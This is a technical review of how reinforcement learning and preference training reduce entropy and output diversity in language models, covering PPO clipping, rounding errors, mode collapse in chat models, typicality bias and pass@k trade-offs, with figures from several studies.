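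One commenter correctly objected that the fluctuating baseline is not the cause. With an exact baseline, "wedding" would still have a positive advantage until its probability reached 1, because it earns more than "party". The example therefore shows how unequal rewards favour a single response, which the objective already requires. If both words earned 1, the baseline would equal 1 after the first sample and every later advantage would be zero, so the post does not explain why the probabilities of equally rewarded answers diverge. Turner added in a footnote that later evidence had made RLHF seem less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when writing the post.

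### Random error from sampling

Real training estimates each update from a few responses, and the resulting errors can lower entropy even when they average to zero. Suppose a model has two right answers with probability 0.5 each, and training gives every sample a reward of 1 without subtracting a baseline. With a step size of 1, the probability of whichever answer the model samples rises to 0.73. Both answers are equally likely to be sampled, so the average probability of each is still 0.5, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 in either case.

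At the next update, the model produces the leading answer 73% of the time, which lowers entropy to 0.47, and the other answer 27% of the time, which raises it to 0.67. Average entropy is now 0.52, so the model is already losing variety even though neither answer has an advantage over the other.

Huang and colleagues call this process variance accumulation. They study training in which every response earns the same reward, so the average update is zero and only sampling error remains. They prove that this error lowers expected entropy if entropy is a concave function of the parameters (its graph curves downwards) along every possible update.

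That condition does not always hold. With two answers, entropy is a concave function of the gap between their logits only until the leading answer reaches a probability of about 0.82. Beyond that point, small errors slightly raise the average entropy. The theorem therefore explains how random error can start a collapse, but it does not prove that entropy must keep falling to zero.

Huang and colleagues tested their theory with a reward of −1 for every response. Their analysis predicts that entropy will fall on average, because sharp drops in a few updates outweigh rises in most. One might expect the opposite, since this reward penalises common responses most often. They report the predicted pattern for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems, but they used a single random seed, which is weak support for a claim about averages over random outcomes.

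Subtracting a baseline reduces this error, and removes it entirely in the two-answer example, because every response receives the average reward and so has an advantage of zero. In ordinary reward training, Huang and colleagues found that runs with a baseline lost less entropy than runs without one, although both reached similar rewards on the training problems.

A baseline cannot remove all the error when a group contains both right and wrong answers. In the example with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, a group of eight responses misses the rarer right answer 17% of the time. If such a group contains a wrong answer, the update raises the common right answer's logit but not the rarer one's. Natural-gradient updates keep the difference between the two logits the same on average, but individual runs can still drift towards one right answer.

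### Clipping and repeated updates

Generating responses is slow, so PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch. These updates all use advantages calculated before the policy changed. If the first update makes a correct response much more likely, later updates keep raising its probability as though it had not already risen. Petrenko and colleagues argue that this reuse amplifies the fall in entropy.

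Clipping is meant to limit how far the policy moves. Let w be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises the average of

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once w exceeds 1.2. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once w drops below 0.8. At the first update on a batch every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

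The limits are relative, so they are tighter for rare tokens in absolute terms. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Making rare tokens in correct responses more likely would usually raise entropy, but clipping limits this increase. Some algorithms, including DAPO, therefore use a higher upper limit.

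Petrenko and colleagues prove that clipping bounds the change in entropy. If the probability ratio of every possible token at a position stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the new entropy is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the old one. At ε = 0.2, one batch could lower entropy by at most 20%. Ten such reductions in a row would remove 89% of the entropy, so the bound still allows a rapid collapse.

Clipping does not enforce the bound's condition. It stops a token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push its probability further. A single large step can also move a ratio from inside the limits to well outside them. Finally, the proof requires the limits to hold for the whole vocabulary, but the objective clips only the tokens in the sampled responses.

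Petrenko and colleagues compared algorithms that differ in how often they reuse samples. RLOO calculates a response's advantage by subtracting the mean reward of the other responses in the group from its own reward, and uses each batch for a single update. LOOP calculates advantages the same way but goes through each batch twice in smaller portions, with clipping. GRPO works like LOOP but also divides advantages by their standard deviation. The tasks were AppWorld, in which a model writes code to operate simulated apps, and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the change in entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs.

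| Model and task | RLOO | LOOP | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | +4% | −53% | −64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | −36% | −60% | −57% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | −29% | not listed | −47% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | +28% | not listed | +40% |

RLOO and LOOP give the most controlled comparison because they use the same advantages. On AppWorld, reusing samples with clipping was associated with a much larger loss of entropy in both models. But entropy also fell under RLOO in two of the four settings, so fresh samples do not prevent the decline. The larger model on AIME is an exception, since its entropy rose under both algorithms, and more under GRPO.

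### Rounding errors

The number format used in training can change which tokens PPO clips. Many projects use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores only about two or three significant decimal digits. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common software setup rounds log-probabilities to this format before calculating the ratio w. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.61, where bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.03125. The calculated ratio for such a token therefore changes in steps of about 3%.

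This rounding provably makes the calculated ratio slightly too high on average, because the exponential function raises the ratio more for an upward error than it lowers it for an equal downward error. The inflated ratio reaches the upper limit too early, which restricts probability increases for rare tokens in correct responses. It also reaches the lower limit too late, which allows larger probability decreases for tokens in wrong responses. DAPO raises the upper limit to preserve entropy, and the rounding partly cancels that change.

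Petrenko and colleagues counted clipped tokens and found that, as predicted, more tokens hit the upper limit and fewer hit the lower one with rounding. The rounding changed the outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, which again suggests that a small number of tokens can have a large effect on entropy.

The average bias in the proof is too small to be a convincing explanation on its own. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the formula gives a bias of about 0.008%, while the clipping limits are at least 20% away from 1. Individual rounding errors are typically more than a hundred times larger than this bias. The counts of clipped tokens are therefore better evidence of the asymmetry than the theorem.

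Numerical precision can also affect how entropy changes during training. Qwen3-8B's entropy collapsed on AppWorld under DAPO with the standard settings. With log-probabilities kept at full precision and training in float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, entropy rose rapidly instead. Float16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Because the experiment made both changes together, it does not isolate the effect of rounding in the clipping ratio.

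A separate rounding problem affects tokens whose probability p is extremely close to 1. The computer rounds 1 − p to zero, which removes part of the gradient. This happened for 30–40% of tokens, many of them in program syntax or standard formatting. Correcting it made much less difference than the other fixes, because the gradients for these tokens are tiny.

Petrenko and colleagues suggest that numerical precision may have caused some reported cases of entropy collapse, but rounding in the clipping ratio cannot account for all of them. They found that this rounding had no measurable effect on RLOO, which does not use clipping, yet the larger model still lost 36% of its entropy when trained with RLOO on AppWorld. Cui and colleagues also saw the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B decline steadily in training without PPO's clipped objective.

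## Mode collapse in chat models

Users often ask chat models for things that have no single right answer, such as a joke or a short story, and many models return much the same reply every time. In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT wrote 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% of them were the same 25 jokes. Researchers call this mode collapse, a name borrowed from work on an older kind of image generator with a similar fault. A model with mode collapse concentrates its outputs on one or a few kinds of response when many would be acceptable.

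### What counts as mode collapse

Low entropy alone does not show mode collapse. A model that always gives 77 as the sum of the primes below 20 has lost no acceptable answers, because 77 is the only correct one.

Mode collapse can also occur in a story's content while the wording stays varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. One story adds a note on the fridge, and another adds a half-read book on the nightstand. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the same pattern in Olmo 3, a family of open models. They sampled 16 stories per prompt from the pretrained model and from the finished reasoning model. The reasoning model's stories had more varied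 word sequences, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.23 for the pretrained model, but the average distance between their embeddings was smaller, at 0.20 compared with 0.54.

Entropy collapse concerns single tokens, and it can occur without mode collapse if every question has one right answer. Mode collapse can also occur without entropy collapse.

A model can keep a consistent style while varying its content. It may begin every reply with a heading and a polite sentence, yet recommend a different book each time. A consistent style is part of mode collapse when the user wanted the style to vary. For example, early versions of ChatGPT usually wrote poems in rhymed four-line stanzas, even when users asked for the style of Walt Whitman, who seldom rhymed.

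### The number 97

The belief that RLHF causes mode collapse comes in large part from *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pretrained, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Given the prompt "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 repeatedly generated responses saying that the question has no single answer. It often assigned probabilities above 99% to the tokens it chose.

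The best-known example is a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 concentrated its probability on 97. When the request was worded differently, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. If one number has 70%, the effective number of answers is at most 7.3, compared with 101 if all the numbers were equally likely. The example is useful because every number is equally acceptable and raters had no obvious reason to reward 97. The collapse also depended on the prompt. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci.

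Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became incoherent. To see why, suppose one token has a probability of 0.99, nine sensible alternatives have 0.001 each, and about 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.001.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine sensible alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
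| 1.4 | 79% | 5% | 15% |
| 1.9 | 13% | 3% | 83% |

The sensible alternatives never get more than a few per cent of the probability, because they share what the most likely token loses with a much larger number of nonsensical tokens.

Conjecture also edited replies part of the way through and let text-davinci-002 continue them. After most edits, the model still reached the same conclusion, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. The entropy at any single token would not show that different wordings led to the same ending.

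The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Conjecture added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, but had fine-tuned it on samples that people rated highly. This method uses no policy gradient, but human ratings still determine which text the model imitates. The model's behavior is therefore not evidence that the RLHF algorithm causes mode collapse, though human preferences remain a possible cause.

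OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, and that model did not settle on 97 when researchers repeated the test. The new tests also had a better baseline, code-davinci-002, the pretrained model from which OpenAI had built both text-davinci-003 and its predecessor. On another random-number prompt, the pretrained model had the lowest entropy of the three, and across four prompts the models showed no consistent order. But the tests covered only a few prompts and measured the entropy of a single token, so they would miss a model that picked numbers evenly but ended every story in the same way. Conjecture cites a model whose stories kept ending at wedding parties after OpenAI researchers trained it too hard on a reward for positive sentiment.

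### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the summariser with PPO at β = 0.05.

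For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries at temperature 1. They measured diversity within a prompt by comparing the 16 summaries of the same post, and diversity across prompts by comparing one summary from each post. The comparison across prompts would expose a model that writes similar text whatever the input. They measured the variety of word sequences, the distance between embeddings, and how often sentences contradicted or entailed each other.

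For a single prompt, the RLHF model's outputs were much less diverse than the supervised model's in words and embeddings, but about as diverse in contradictions. Across prompts, the differences were much smaller. Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for a second family of models, OPT, which they trained in a similar way. The table shows the smallest and largest of the five OPT sizes.

| Measure | 125M, supervised | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, supervised | 6.7B, RLHF |
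|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences, one prompt | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Embedding distance, one prompt | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Word sequences, across prompts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Embedding distance, across prompts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The loss of diversity within one prompt is large at both sizes. Kirk and colleagues also describe their results as the first rigorous demonstration of mode collapse across prompts, but the evidence for this is weaker because the largest OPT model shows no difference on these two measures.

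They also varied the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 1. Diversity fell as β increased, when it should have risen, which suggests that training ended far from its target.

On general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between RLHF and supervised models. They suspect that their measures, designed for short texts, work poorly on long replies. Another possible reason is that the supervised model had lost diversity too, because it learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which was itself trained with RLHF.

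### Which stage removes the diversity

Comparing a reward-trained model only with the supervised model it started from misses any diversity that supervised fine-tuning had already removed. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) followed a series of models through each training stage. They measured the diversity of token predictions separately from that of finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite this work for the view that the reward step causes the collapse in creative tasks.

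In later measurements on open models, a larger share of the diversity loss occurs in the supervised stage. Most of these models then go through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO has the same KL-penalised target as RLHF. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each stage. Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 over 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. The versions were Think, which learns to write out its reasoning; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which goes straight from pretraining to training on verifiable rewards. Both groups measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings, which the table shows as a percentage of the pretrained model's value.

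| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, poems | 46 | 24 | not listed |
| Olmo 3 Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in every model that had it, but it also comes first, when there is the most diversity to lose. DPO removed 48% of the remaining diversity in Tülu 3, 37% in Instruct and 11% in Think. In the largest OPT model, PPO removed 87% of the remaining embedding distance. Preference training can therefore remove much of the remaining diversity even when it accounts for less of the total loss than supervised fine-tuning. RL-Zero shows that rewards for correctness need not reduce diversity much, although it also follows instructions far less well than Instruct and Think.

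The training data probably matter as much as the method. Think's supervised examples came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's supervised checkpoint and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This suggests that the sources matter, but it wasn't a controlled test because the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had themselves been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have caused some of the loss at Think's supervised stage.

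Training a chat model to imitate people can broaden its answers rather than narrow them. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small chat models with people who had answered three large social surveys. They calculated the chance that two independent answers to a question coincide, and divided the model's figure by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as people do. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough real answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured the similarity of solutions instead, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides.

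Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model. This bound is useful for short survey answers. For a long reply, the divergence can easily exceed 1 nat, which makes the bound uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

The chat template may add to the loss of diversity. Chat software wraps each message in a template with markers for the speaker's role, which people do not use with a pretrained model. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these markers restrict what a model writes, even at high temperatures. A comparison between a chat model and its pretrained version may therefore partly measure the effect of the template.

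### A study that found no worsening

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) reports that instruction tuning and RLHF do not worsen what it calls stylistic collapse. The study covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. For each model, it divides the rates of 24 stylistic features, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", by their rates in human text. It uses four pairs of models to compare these results before and after post-training.

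| Model | Average ratio, pretrained | Average ratio, post-trained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average rose in three of the four pairs. None of the changes is statistically significant, but the test could not detect even a thirteenfold increase, so it has little power to rule out a harmful effect. The rise in OLMo-1B comes mostly from headings, which the post-trained model used about 2,100 times as often as people did. Only the two Llama pairs included RLHF, and the comparison does not separate its effect from that of supervised fine-tuning.

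The features also measure style, which is distinct from mode collapse. A model that puts a heading on every reply scores far from human text, even if every reply makes a different point. Mahapatra's results are better evidence of a shared style than of a narrower range of answers, and they do not contradict the drop that Kirk and colleagues measured.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to the people who compare replies. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to read. If raters carry this habit into their work, they will favour typical text over unusual text of equal quality, and the reward model will learn to do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and represent it by adding a term to the reward:

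r(y) = u(y) + α ln π₀(y)

Here u is the true quality of a response, π₀ is its probability under the pretrained model, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term.) Putting this reward into the formula for the target distribution turns the extra term into a power of π₀:

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(u(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for equally good responses, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. The power has the same effect as a lower temperature. Suppose A, B, C and D in the four-response example are equally good, α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. The exponent is then 6.7, which raises the probability of A from 0.40 to 0.87 and cuts the effective number of responses from 3.6 to 1.5. Without the bias, the target would keep the original probabilities. This collapse would happen even with a perfect optimiser and a reward model that matched the raters exactly.

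The value 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

The estimates of α are clearly above zero, but they don't establish that the raters were biased. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, and a pretrained model may give higher probability to the clearer one. Part of α could therefore reflect reasonable judgements of quality.

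The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability of the response. The two are equal for one-token responses. But if two 100-token responses have averages that differ by 0.2 nats, and β is 0.1, a bias based on the average multiplies the odds of the more typical response by about 3, while a bias based on the total multiplies them by e¹¹⁴. The data support the smaller figure, although it would also be enormous if β were 0.001.

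Typicality bias in preference data cannot explain all mode collapse. Tülu 3 had lost more than half of its diversity before DPO began. Sharpening also makes the pretrained model's most likely outputs even more likely, but the numbers text-davinci-002 chose most often seemed unrelated to those davinci chose most often. The bias is a plausible cause of some mode collapse, but the evidence does not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is the fundamental cause.

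### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to each prompt, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. The model writes the probabilities as text, and they don't necessarily match the probabilities from which the software samples.

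In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests. On Tülu 3 after DPO, it recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
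| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain in diversity comes from asking for a list, because the model can avoid repeating jokes it has already listed. For poems and stories, most of the gain comes from asking for probabilities.

An independent test of Verbalized Sampling was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used simple questions with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers that a model produced. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The method may therefore suit creative writing better than listing facts.

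These results show that a collapsed model can still produce many of the responses it no longer gives by default. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem by themselves, but the change they tested was to stop Think from writing out its reasoning, which left diversity as low as before. A different prompt can recover much more, although in Tülu 3 about a third of the original diversity was not recovered.

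### Whether different models give the same answers

Switching to another model gives a user new ideas only if the two models have collapsed onto different answers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found high homogeneity across a wide range of model families and sizes.

Typicality bias would produce this kind of agreement. Suppose two companies pretrain on similar text, so both models start with the probabilities in the four-response example, and training on ratings with the same bias sharpens both with the exponent of 6.7. The chance that the two models give the same response then rises from 30% to 77%. If random drift during training caused the collapse instead, each model could settle on a different response, and a user could regain some variety by using several models.

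Shared training data have a similar effect. Developers often fine-tune their models on the outputs of other companies' models. Olmo 3 Instruct's data, for example, include replies from GPT-4. A model trained this way learns the other model's most common answers along with its skills.

The models share a style. In Mahapatra's counts, 12 of 13 models used numbered lists more often than people do, and seven used "delve into" more than ten times as often. But the models wrote only essays, on just 15 topics, so some of the similarity comes from the task.

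### When narrowing helps, and who pays when it doesn't

For a factual question, users want the right answer every time. Less varied answers also help when the facts are uncertain. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, replying "probably" every time is more useful than replying "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the other 20%, because every user then learns that the claim is uncertain.

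Refusals need even more consistency. If a model refuses a request for dangerous instructions 99% of the time, somebody who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them at least once, by the same formula as pass@k.

Consistency does harm when the model's favoured answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Taking the most frequent of a model's 16 answers to a question was less accurate than taking its single most likely answer. A user who repeats a question to check the reply will often see the same misconception again and may trust it more.

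To find how much of the loss was harmful, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in diversity among all outputs with the drop among correct ones. On instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct outputs. The figure was between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost diversity had consisted of mistakes.

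Creative writing has no such test. On story prompts, an automated judge preferred the post-trained Olmo models to the pretrained one more than 97% of the time, while the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who asks for one story gets a better one and may not notice the loss of variety, but an editor or teacher who reads hundreds of stories from different users sees the repetition. Raters compare two replies at a time, so they don't penalize a plot that thousands of other users have already received.

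Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents are affected more directly, because a model that gives too narrow a range of answers understates how much people disagree. People with less common views may also lose representation. Think lost 78% of the pretrained model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures cannot identify which viewpoints disappeared, or whether any did.

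Mode collapse also hurts developers who train other models on a collapsed model's text. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, and fine-tuned three small models on them. The small models averaged 32.8% on three benchmarks before fine-tuning. They averaged 30.6% after fine-tuning on problems written one at a time, 34.3% after fine-tuning on problems requested as a list, and 36.1% after fine-tuning on problems from Verbalized Sampling.

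## What lower entropy costs in reasoning training

When researchers train reasoning models on checkable answers, entropy usually falls while accuracy rises. Cui and colleagues, whose covariance formula describes the fall, also measured how closely the two go together. They trained 11 base models on mathematics and code, with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty, and compared per-token entropy H with accuracy R on held-out problems. In every run the points lay close to one kind of curve:

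R = −a exp(H) + b

Cui and colleagues fitted the constants a and b to each run. Since exp(H) is roughly the effective number of choices at each token, accuracy plotted against that number gives a straight line. In a made-up run with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy rises from 16% to 37% as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 50% as entropy falls to zero. They call this last figure, b − a, the ceiling because the curve allows no further gain once entropy reaches zero.

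The first 200 of the 2,400 gradient steps used up 73% of the entropy on average and produced 76% of the gain in accuracy. More than 93% of the gain came in the first 800 steps, so the last two thirds of the training added very little. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Training the same model with three different algorithms produced the same curve, which suggests that a and b depend on the model and its training data.

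Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern may not be universal, because entropy behaved differently in projects that used other starting models or training responses that did not come from the policy. A good fit also doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, because both change quickly at first and slowly later, and two such quantities often trace a smooth curve regardless of how they are related. The ceiling applies only to runs that stay on the curve. When Cui and colleagues slowed the fall in entropy by restraining the updates on a few tokens, their models reached higher accuracy than models trained with ordinary GRPO and had more than ten times the entropy.

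The curve shows accuracy with one response per problem, so it does not show how well a user would do by sampling many responses and checking them.

### When more attempts reverse the result

As the earlier example of two problems showed, training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64. If the chances of success go from 0.5 and 0.05 to 0.95 and 0, the trained model falls behind at only three attempts:

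| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 50.0% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models and started a long dispute about what it means. It compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. As in the two-problem example, training increased both the number of Minerva problems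 that a 7-billion-parameter model solved almost every time and the number it never solved.

Lucky guesses could explain the base models' lead, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also led in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

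They go further and conclude that the trained model's abilities are bounded by those of the base model. They found that on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the problems the trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those the base model could solve. The base model also gave high probability per token to a trained model's responses to two problems. But two problems are a small sample, and the softmax gives every response some probability, so whether a solution counts as "already present" in the base model depends on how many attempts one allows.

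However, a model of the same size trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts, so the network could learn more solutions than it had found by trial and error. Yue and colleagues also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, but the choice made little difference. For all six, pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

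Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. The ProRL project (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues' tests of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model offer some support to each side. The model kept its lead on one graph-colouring puzzle, but overall the questions it could no longer solve outnumbered those it could newly solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagreed with Yue and colleagues.

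### Training on problems the model already solves

A fall in pass@256 is a net result, which can hide gains on some problems behind larger losses on others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training makes such losses likely because it spends most of its updates on problems the model can already solve. If p is the chance of solving a problem, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

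k (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 256, this rate is about 198 when p is 0.001, but only 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Training software typically samples eight responses to each problem, so a problem with even one correct response has an estimated p of at least 1/8. By this estimate, further updates on that problem can barely improve pass@256. They can still make the model's most likely solutions even more likely, and because the model uses the same weights for every problem, it may lose solutions to other problems as a result.

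One success in eight responses is weak evidence that p is as high as 1/8. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in 8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 92%, so it has some room to improve. Yuan and colleagues account for this uncertainty with a Bayesian estimate and still find that 97% of the possible benefit comes from problems with no success among the eight responses. GRPO normally learns nothing from those problems because every advantage is zero.

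Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. The share of training spent on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on new problems from the same source stayed near 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

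Yuan and colleagues then tested the explanation by restricting which problems could change the model. When they updated only on problems with no right answer among the eight responses, pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. When they updated only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and it fell further for problems the model solved more often. An update on eight wrong answers has no right answer to reinforce, so it lowers the probability of those responses, and the softmax spreads that probability over all the others. The gain may therefore come from this broader distribution as well as from avoiding solved problems.

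They also followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Luck accounts for part of the gain, because a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of being solved at least once in another 256. The experiment with restricted updates is better evidence against the conclusion that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. It doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' measurements of ordinary training, since Yuan and colleagues saw the same decline.

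A method based on this account, which skips problems the model has already solved, kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on four benchmarks. It was somewhat less accurate than GRPO at the first attempt, scoring 37.1% on a set of olympiad problems compared with GRPO's 39.6%. Yuan and colleagues tested only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

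Overtraining can also start before a model is trained on reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares versions of a model given different amounts of supervised fine-tuning. Versions with higher pass@1 before reinforcement learning tended to reach a lower peak pass@10 afterwards, with a correlation of −0.75. The paper's explanation is that supervised training had already used up the entropy that reinforcement learning needs to find new solutions.

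### Routes that the model no longer starts

A model might lose a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it never begins it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these possibilities with Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every valid solution, so researchers can count how many a model still finds. Zhou and Li call the first number and operation of a solution its entrance. Both solutions above have the entrance "4 ×", and others begin with "7 ×" or "5 −".

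The researchers followed a PPO run and a GRPO run on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. For each puzzle, they sampled 320 responses and calculated coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once.

| Run and training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
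| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
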